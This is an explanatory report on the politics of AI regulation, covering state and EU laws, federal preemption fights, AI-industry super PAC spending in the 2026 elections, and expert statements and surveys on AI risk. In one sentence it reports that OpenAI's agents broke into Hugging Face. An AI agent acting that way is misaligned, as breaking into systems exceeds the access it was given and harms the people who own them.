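Companies and their allies repeatedly make three arguments: that rules stifle innovation, that differing state laws create an unworkable patchwork, and that China will win if America slows down. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the innovation argument appeared in 16 per cent of articles and complaints about inconsistent rules appeared in 7 per cent. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about an AI race, were among the three most common arguments.

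Some rules stifle innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. But that law applies to a two-person app maker as well as to Google, while the main duties in California's frontier AI law apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties are mostly to publish plans and report accidents. The California law took effect in January 2026, and the laboratories kept releasing frontier models all year, though nobody knows what they would have released without it.

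Stricter proposals would slow the companies down, and some are meant to. If a law made laboratories wait 60 days before using a new model in research, its supporters would have to concede that it would slow progress and argue that the added safety was worth the delay.

The argument that differing state laws create a patchwork starts from the number of state bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 on AI in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, cites a real conflict in some online safety laws, which require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Keith (2026) reports his warning that such conflicts burden small businesses most, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

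CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how state laws affect adoption.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is weaker for laws on catastrophic risk, which are few and similar. The laws in California and New York, a failed bill in Utah and the main bill in Congress all cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A laboratory could satisfy most of them with one safety plan. The argument is also a better case for a national standard than for banning state laws without replacing them.

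The third argument is often made together with the second. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) summarises the industry's view that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an edge. Chinese laboratories are close enough behind American ones that a long delay would matter, and American rules would not stop a Chinese model from causing a catastrophe.

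How much a rule helps China depends on what it delays. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and a law adds a month of testing before each release. If their researchers can work on the next model during the testing, the lead falls to five months and stays there. But if a law slowed American research itself by a tenth while Chinese research continued at the same speed, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear in five years. Most rules that legislators have passed are closer to the first kind, and the slowdown that laboratory leaders now propose is closer to the second. That is one reason Amodei wants an agreement with authoritarian states.

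China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023 it has made chatbot providers pass a security assessment before serving the public, although much of the assessment concerns censorship.

Nvidia's conduct fits poorly with the idea that America must win an AI race. Jensen Huang lobbied for months to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and the Trump administration agreed in December 2025. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Anthropic is more consistent, because it opposes such sales.

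### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. After early amendments, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, report safety incidents within 72 hours, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

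The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, but opposition grew over the summer. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator objected. Meta argued that developers of open models could not take responsibility for what other people did with those models.

The angriest dispute was over whether developers could go to prison. The bill required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and in June Y Combinator and a group of start-ups warned in a letter that developers could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied, correctly, that perjury means swearing to something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. The criminal penalty was real, but the critics misdescribed what would trigger it.

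Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It asked them to drop a planned new regulator and to penalise companies for the harm they caused instead of for poor precautions beforehand. On 15 August, an Assembly committee made several of the changes Anthropic wanted and also removed the perjury clause.

OpenAI came out against the bill six days later, so the threat of prison cannot have been its main objection. It argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Elon Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered his company, xAI.

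Both chambers passed the amended bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He asked for more evidence and objected that the bill singled out large models when smaller ones might be as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. That makes it doubtful that model size was his main objection.

| Subject | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
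|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of precaution | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | The developer's own published plan |
| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause | None |
| State penalties | Possible before any harm | Mostly after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | A smaller board | None |
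| Yearly outside audit | Required | Required | Not required |
| Full shutdown ability | Required | Required | Not required |

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. Trade groups had opposed the bill, though it is hard to trace the removal to any one of them. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

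California's second bill kept most of the first bill's rules that produce information and dropped those that limited what a developer could release. Lobbying probably contributed, because companies had fought hardest against the rules that were dropped. But members of Congress from Newsom's party had also urged him to veto the first bill, and the experts he consulted afterwards recommended disclosure. It is unclear from the record how much each of these influences mattered.

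### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it, and she proposed replacing most of it with text from California's AI law. The version she and legislators agreed on that December dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. AI investors also paid for a campaign against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

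The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for such models instead of binding duties. According to Wei and colleagues, Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, had lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral. Their interviewees also said companies had tried to widen an exemption for open models and raise the computing threshold for the strictest rules.

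The companies got part of what they wanted. The final EU AI Act still imposes binding duties, but the strictest apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and open models are exempt from some of the others. Companies then helped draft the code of practice that explains how to comply. According to a critique cited by Birhane and colleagues, each draft was weaker than the last, and protections for human rights eventually became optional. Meta still refused to sign the final version.

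In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left in place the duties on the most capable models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. The industry therefore had more success with rules on present harms, such as biased hiring, than with rules on catastrophic risks.

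### The fight over federal preemption

A federal law or order preempts state laws on the same subject when it overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists* (2026), from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, names Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft as supporters of blanket preemption. Anthropic also lobbied on the AI provisions, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt.

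On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Republican governors and state attorneys general had joined Democrats in opposing it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once he had lost.

The Trump administration then tried to bypass Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, believes a president has no power to cancel state laws.

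Even without that power, the administration could discourage states from acting. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, after xAI sued to strike down Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI and the Justice Department also sued, the state replaced the law with a weaker one. xAI's role in Colorado was public, but the White House's letter to Utah doesn't show whether a company was behind it.

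In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted some state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a joint letter, 203 state legislators predicted that companies would use the preemption against state measures in court. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, said later that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

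In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the same two members had turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These are the core of what California and New York require.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Under her outline of 19 November, federal law would override state rules only where they are weaker, so states could keep stricter ones. The revision would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and the full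 text of the revised bill was not public.

### Promises in place of law

Companies can also offer to regulate themselves. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House, among other things, to test models before release and protect their weights from theft. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought such promises set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that promises can still be useful, since companies can adopt them much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

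*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. A low score means that the public could not check whether a company had kept its promises, but it does not prove that the company broke them. The company may have done the work without disclosing it, which is sensible for some security measures.

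In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it either. A law can make such promises enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer chooses what goes into its safety plan, but it must follow the plan once it is published, and the state can fine the developer if it does not.

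The September agreement has not headed off the FRONTIER Act, which has since become stricter, though the election is the more likely reason.

### How much the money changes

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which covered 2,664 written comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, found that businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals, even after accounting for comment length. This counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence.

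Businesses also speak through trade associations, which weakens the result as evidence of restraint. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of single companies, so companies may be leaving the detailed argument to them. Citing more sources does not guarantee influence. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules, but also that about two-thirds of the comments that agencies mentioned led to no change in the binding text.

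Political scientists have had trouble finding a strong link between lobbying money and policy results. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found almost no correlation between a side's resources and its success. Wealthy groups often fought on both sides, and on most issues policy didn't change. But in a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed policies, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that business groups and the rich had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost none.

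A weak effect can still be worth paying for:

expected gain from lobbying = (value of the outcome × change in its probability) − cost of the lobbying

Lobbying can be profitable even when it barely changes a law's chance of passing. Suppose a law would cost a company $2 billion, and $5 million of lobbying lowers the chance of its passing by half a percentage point. The lobbying saves the company an expected $10 million, twice what it spent, but researchers could not detect so small a change by comparing a few dozen laws. The economist Karam Kang estimated in 2016 that energy companies' lobbying had only a very small effect on whether Congress passed a policy, but an average return of more than 130 per cent.

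Baumgartner's finding that policy seldom changes also helps explain the industry's uneven record on AI. Opponents of SB 1047 had to persuade only one governor to stop it, while companies that want to override state laws need a majority in both houses of Congress and have so far failed. Attempts to block a bill can also fail, as in May 2026, when CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it would add to the patchwork of state laws, and he signed it.

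## Election spending by AI companies and investors

Unlike lobbying, election spending can change who holds office, and it can make sitting politicians afraid of losing their seats. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter limits on such spending. The money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation.

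### How the money moves

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, but they must name their donors in federal filings. A 501(c)(4) non-profit does not have to name its donors, and when it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the non-profit's name.

Leading the Future, the network that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman finance, has a central super PAC that passes money to two others. Think Big spends on Democratic candidates and American Mission on Republican ones, and each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. A Democratic voter who sees an ad from Think Big cannot easily tell that the same donors are promoting Trump's allies elsewhere. The rival network, Public First, also has an arm for each party. Its non-profit, Public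 First Action, sent nearly $10 million to the Democratic arm that quarter.

The makers of Leading the Future's ads are also hard to identify. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Think Big paid $21.3 million to one new Delaware company and American Mission paid $17.4 million to another. Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May that these arrangements hide the real suppliers, which the rules require committees to disclose. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. In October, the commission had too few members to rule on the complaint.

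### The model from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules for crypto, and supported friendly ones in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who led the Senate Banking Committee. Its ads were mostly about subjects other than crypto.

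Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Only 12 of those wins came in closely fought states or districts, but Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said members of both parties were scared that AI companies would repeat Fairshake's record.

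Leading the Future and Fairshake share people as well as a method. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, also works for Fairshake, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are among the largest donors to both. But crypto companies had faced no rival network with money from their own industry. Their biggest victory, Brown's defeat, was also temporary, because he won a Senate seat again in 2026.

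### The groups and their donors

Andreessen and Horowitz have each given Leading the Future $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, have given $25 million together, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counts only $80.8 million in filings by the network's super PACs, though pledges and gifts to its non-profit may explain the difference. OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the network, but OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

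Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). By the election, the company had given $40 million, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide from an advocacy institute (Gage, 2026). Dario Amodei gave another $1 million to Public First's super PAC.

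Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, and a spokesman said the first gift was only for educating the public about AI policy. The condition limits what the gift pays for directly, but it has less effect on how much Public First Action can spend on elections. For example, a non-profit with $20 million might plan to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company gives it $10 million for education alone, it can spend all $20 million of its own money on elections without cutting its education budget. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because Public First Action does not publish its donors or their conditions.

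The two networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. According to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some safeguards, such as protecting children online. They differ mostly over whether federal law should override stricter state laws on AI, as Leading the Future wants.

Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, a committee focused on state politics, and $20 million to another in California, partly to counter state regulation of AI. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers started in June 2026, opposes all such industry spending. Teachers' unions and employees of AI companies fund it, and it wants strict safety rules, stronger workers' rights and an end to what it regards as billionaires buying elections.

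### Advertisements that leave out AI

Most ads from both networks did not mention AI. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a lawyer seeking the Republican nomination for a House seat in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Its first ad mentioned American technology investment and beating China, but not AI itself. Public First's network praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs, also without mentioning AI.

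Super PACs talk about the issues that move voters, and AI seldom did. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. Mentioning AI could also backfire on the industry's candidates. About three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC, although Guardrails Alliance commissioned that poll.

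These ads therefore did little to change what voters thought about AI or its dangers. A politician who wins with help from the ads knows who paid for them but has no mandate from voters on AI policy.

By the autumn, other campaigners were talking about technology. Democrats ran 659 ads that mentioned data centres, after running none between 2020 and 2024, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026).

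### Campaigns to change opinion about AI

Leading the Future set up a separate non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, to argue about AI policy directly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules instead of state ones.

In May 2026 *Wired* reported that Build American AI had used outside firms to recruit influencers with left-of-centre audiences. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a hostile summary, says the influencers' posts on TikTok and Instagram did not disclose that they were advertising. Build American AI is a poor example of a front group, because its link to Leading the Future was public from the start.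 But viewers who took a post for the speaker's own opinion would have been misled about who was behind it, as they would be by a front group.

Anthropic's restricted gifts also paid for efforts to persuade people about AI policy. This kind of spending is the most directly relevant to public beliefs about catastrophic risk. It is also the hardest to measure, because federal election filings are designed to record spending on candidates.

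### The Bores primary

The two networks mostly avoided each other's races. The main exception was the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state Assembly member and former data scientist at the software company Palantir who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI models. Leading the Future made him its first target.

In its early messages to voters, Think Big accused Bores of hypocrisy on immigration because his former employer, Palantir, works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. Bores replied that he had left Palantir over that work and that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was helping to pay for the attacks. Later, Think Big pointed out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022.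 Think Big asked in one ad, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

Unusually, Public First's network made AI the reason to vote for Bores. It told voters that he had seen the danger of unregulated AI as a computer engineer and had written a law to hold large technology companies accountable. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, spent at least $1.7 million supporting him. Its largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, both of whom work on AI safety.

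Groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million supporting Bores, including $15 million by Public First's own count, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found $21.3 million in federal records from the two main networks, Public First and Leading the Future, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million. Public First's higher figure may include spending that it did not have to report as campaigning.

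Bores came second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Leading the Future had helped defeat the politician it most opposed, but Lasher's position on AI was much the same as Bores's. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

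Some of Bores's allies think the attacks did him more good than harm. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that campaigned for California's transparency law, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The attacks brought Bores national attention, and he had said in February that they were helping. But his supporters' $19 million presumably helped too, and candidates often become better known as an election approaches, so Calvin's figures don't show how much the attacks contributed.

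The fight helped Public First raise money. The group collected $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman abandoned a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

### The November results

The Leading the Future network spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won their seats, according to NDTV Profit. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. They included Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills and will represent San Francisco in the House. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won a closely divided district.

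In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC for candidates who favour data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting her. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

NDTV Profit counted two of Leading the Future's races as undecided. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost one of them, in Mississippi, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*. Leading the Future's final record is therefore 41 or 42 wins in 48 races.

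Published figures for the spending differ by tens of millions of dollars:

| Source | What it counts | Industry side | Pro-regulation side |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Spending by the two main networks | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by Public First's own count |
| Citation Needed | Reported spending for or against federal candidates by Leading the Future's network | $37.3 million | Not included |
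| Gage | The same kind of spending by all AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

Citation Needed's figure fits the other evidence best. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's primary spending at $27.4 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts its general election spending at about $10 million. Together these come to about $37.4 million, almost exactly Citation Needed's total. Gage's count seems to miss some spending, since it includes $3.2 million for Graham and Citation Needed's includes $5.2 million, but this difference explains only part of the gap.

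The larger totals probably include spending outside federal races. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the election for governor of Florida. Public First's $63 million is nearly $19 million more than Gage found for all the pro-regulation groups combined, so a large part of it must be spending that her source does not cover, such as issue advertising or gifts to other committees.

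### Why win rates say little

A network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The seats it gains by spending are

candidates elected − candidates who would have won without the money

Only the first number is public. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, by Gage's count, and lost all of them. If, hypothetically, each of its other 45 candidates had a 90 per cent chance of winning without the network's money, about 40 or 41 would have won anyway. Its record of 41 or 42 wins would then be weak evidence that the spending had changed any results.

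Public First's victories are also hard to interpret, because most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost in an election that gave Democrats at least 259 House seats. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, in The New Republic, calls it the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, another pro-regulation group, targeted ten politicians between them in the general election. All ten lost, but most were Republicans. An unpopular war in Iran and the cost of living also hurt Republicans. Colom won in Mississippi, which Trump had carried by 20 points, by campaigning on living costs and healthcare, so Graham could have lost in South Carolina without any argument over data centres.

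Research on advertising suggests that the money matters more in primaries than in general elections. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on votes in general elections, where most voters have already chosen a party, is zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and voters often know little about any of them. Few of the experiments tested television ads. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people and found that the average ad moved vote choice by less than one percentage point.

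A small effect can decide a close primary. After Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, she led by little more than 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). If the ads won over 600 people who would otherwise have voted for her opponent, they probably saved her seat. In Montana, Aaron Flint won a Republican primary by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 on ads for him, but Trump had also endorsed him, so the ads may have made little difference. Flint lost in November.

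By late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent most of its money in primaries because it thought ads could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. Critics say both networks retreated from the general election because voters had turned against AI, which is compatible with Leading the Future's explanation.

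### What influence would look like

Leading the Future and Public First can affect the law without winning many seats. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, said in a June 2026 report carried by the radio network Michigan Public that a junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that a major aim of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Leading the Future's message is that anyone who champions strict rules may face an $8 million attack, while Public First promises to help them. If the threat worked perfectly, Leading the Future would never have to carry it out, because nobody would introduce the bills it opposes.

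To test whether the threat of industry money affects legislation, a researcher would have to compare politicians who faced that threat with similar ones who did not, and see whether they sponsored fewer AI bills or weakened the ones they had. Abandoned drafts and interviews with staff could help. Counting how the winners vote is easier but can mislead, because both networks choose candidates who already lean their way. Members who changed position after receiving support would be more informative. The Congress elected in November does not meet until January 2027, so it has no votes to study yet.

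There is only weak early evidence that this spending has intimidated politicians. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal safeguards. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argues that members of Congress now fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money. But these are public statements, and politicians who praise safeguards can still let a bill die in committee.

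Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network therefore does not need a majority to stop a bill. Leading the Future and Public First both plan to spend again in 2028, and Public First's plans include races for president, governor and state legislatures, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026).

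## Scientists' efforts to establish agreement on AI risk

The election advertisements gave voters almost no information about how dangerous AI might be. Some scientists have tried to inform the public and officials by showing how much experts agree. Tobacco and oil companies had profited from making experts look more divided than they were, and climate scientists in particular responded by counting how many experts agreed and writing joint reports.

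AI researchers have used open statements, surveys and jointly written assessments to establish agreement on AI risk. An open statement shows that its signatories accept the text, but not how many of their colleagues would refuse to sign it. A survey can estimate how common a view is if the people who respond resemble those who don't. A joint assessment shows what a group of experts can accept after reviewing the evidence and arguing over a draft, though the result depends heavily on who chose the group.

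### Open statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, also signed.

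After the statement, nobody could fairly call worry about extinction from AI a fringe view. But the statement gave no probability and proposed no policy. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as one who put it at 50 per cent, and an executive could sign it without promising to do anything.

In October 2025, a Future of Life Institute statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not. The wide agreement of 2023 had evidently depended in part on not specifying a policy. The statement later passed 100,000 signatures, but because anyone could sign, that number is weak evidence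 of expert opinion.

The third statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry in July 2026. All 1,134 people who signed by the end of the first day worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident had rattled even Sam Altman.

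The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made this sound like a demand to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it more accurately as a request for help building the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. An employee who wanted to continue at full speed for now could have signed.

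Signing the open letter probably carried little risk for many employees of these companies. Dario Amodei signed it himself, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Employees know things that outsiders do not, so their signatures would be strong evidence of concern if signing had put their jobs at risk. It is also unknown what share of the relevant staff declined to sign.

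### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 it asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

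The wording of the questions had a large effect on the answers. AI Impacts asked another group a narrower question, about extinction or loss of power caused by a failure to control advanced AI, and their median answer was higher, at 10 per cent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. The groups were random samples of the same respondents, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Wording had an even larger effect on answers about timing. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for machines that could fully automate every occupation it was 2116.

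The respondents gave these answers before three years of fast progress, so the answers are now mostly of historical interest, though the survey is still useful for learning how to read a median.

It had 2,778 respondents, or about 15 per cent of those invited. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate how common worry is, and the size of the error is easy to work out:

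true share = (observed share ÷ r) ÷ (observed share ÷ r + 1 − observed share)

About 40 per cent of survey respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent, but the share among all researchers depends on who chose to answer. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, the true share would be 18 per cent. If they were half as likely, it would be 57 per cent. In either case, at least a substantial minority of the field takes the danger seriously, but the survey alone cannot establish whether a majority does.

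AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method as stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers. It cites a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that had 53 per cent more respondents but a response rate of 4 per cent. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for bias in who replies.

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 international experts on 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. This process can correct mistakes, but people may also change their answers just to conform to the group, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

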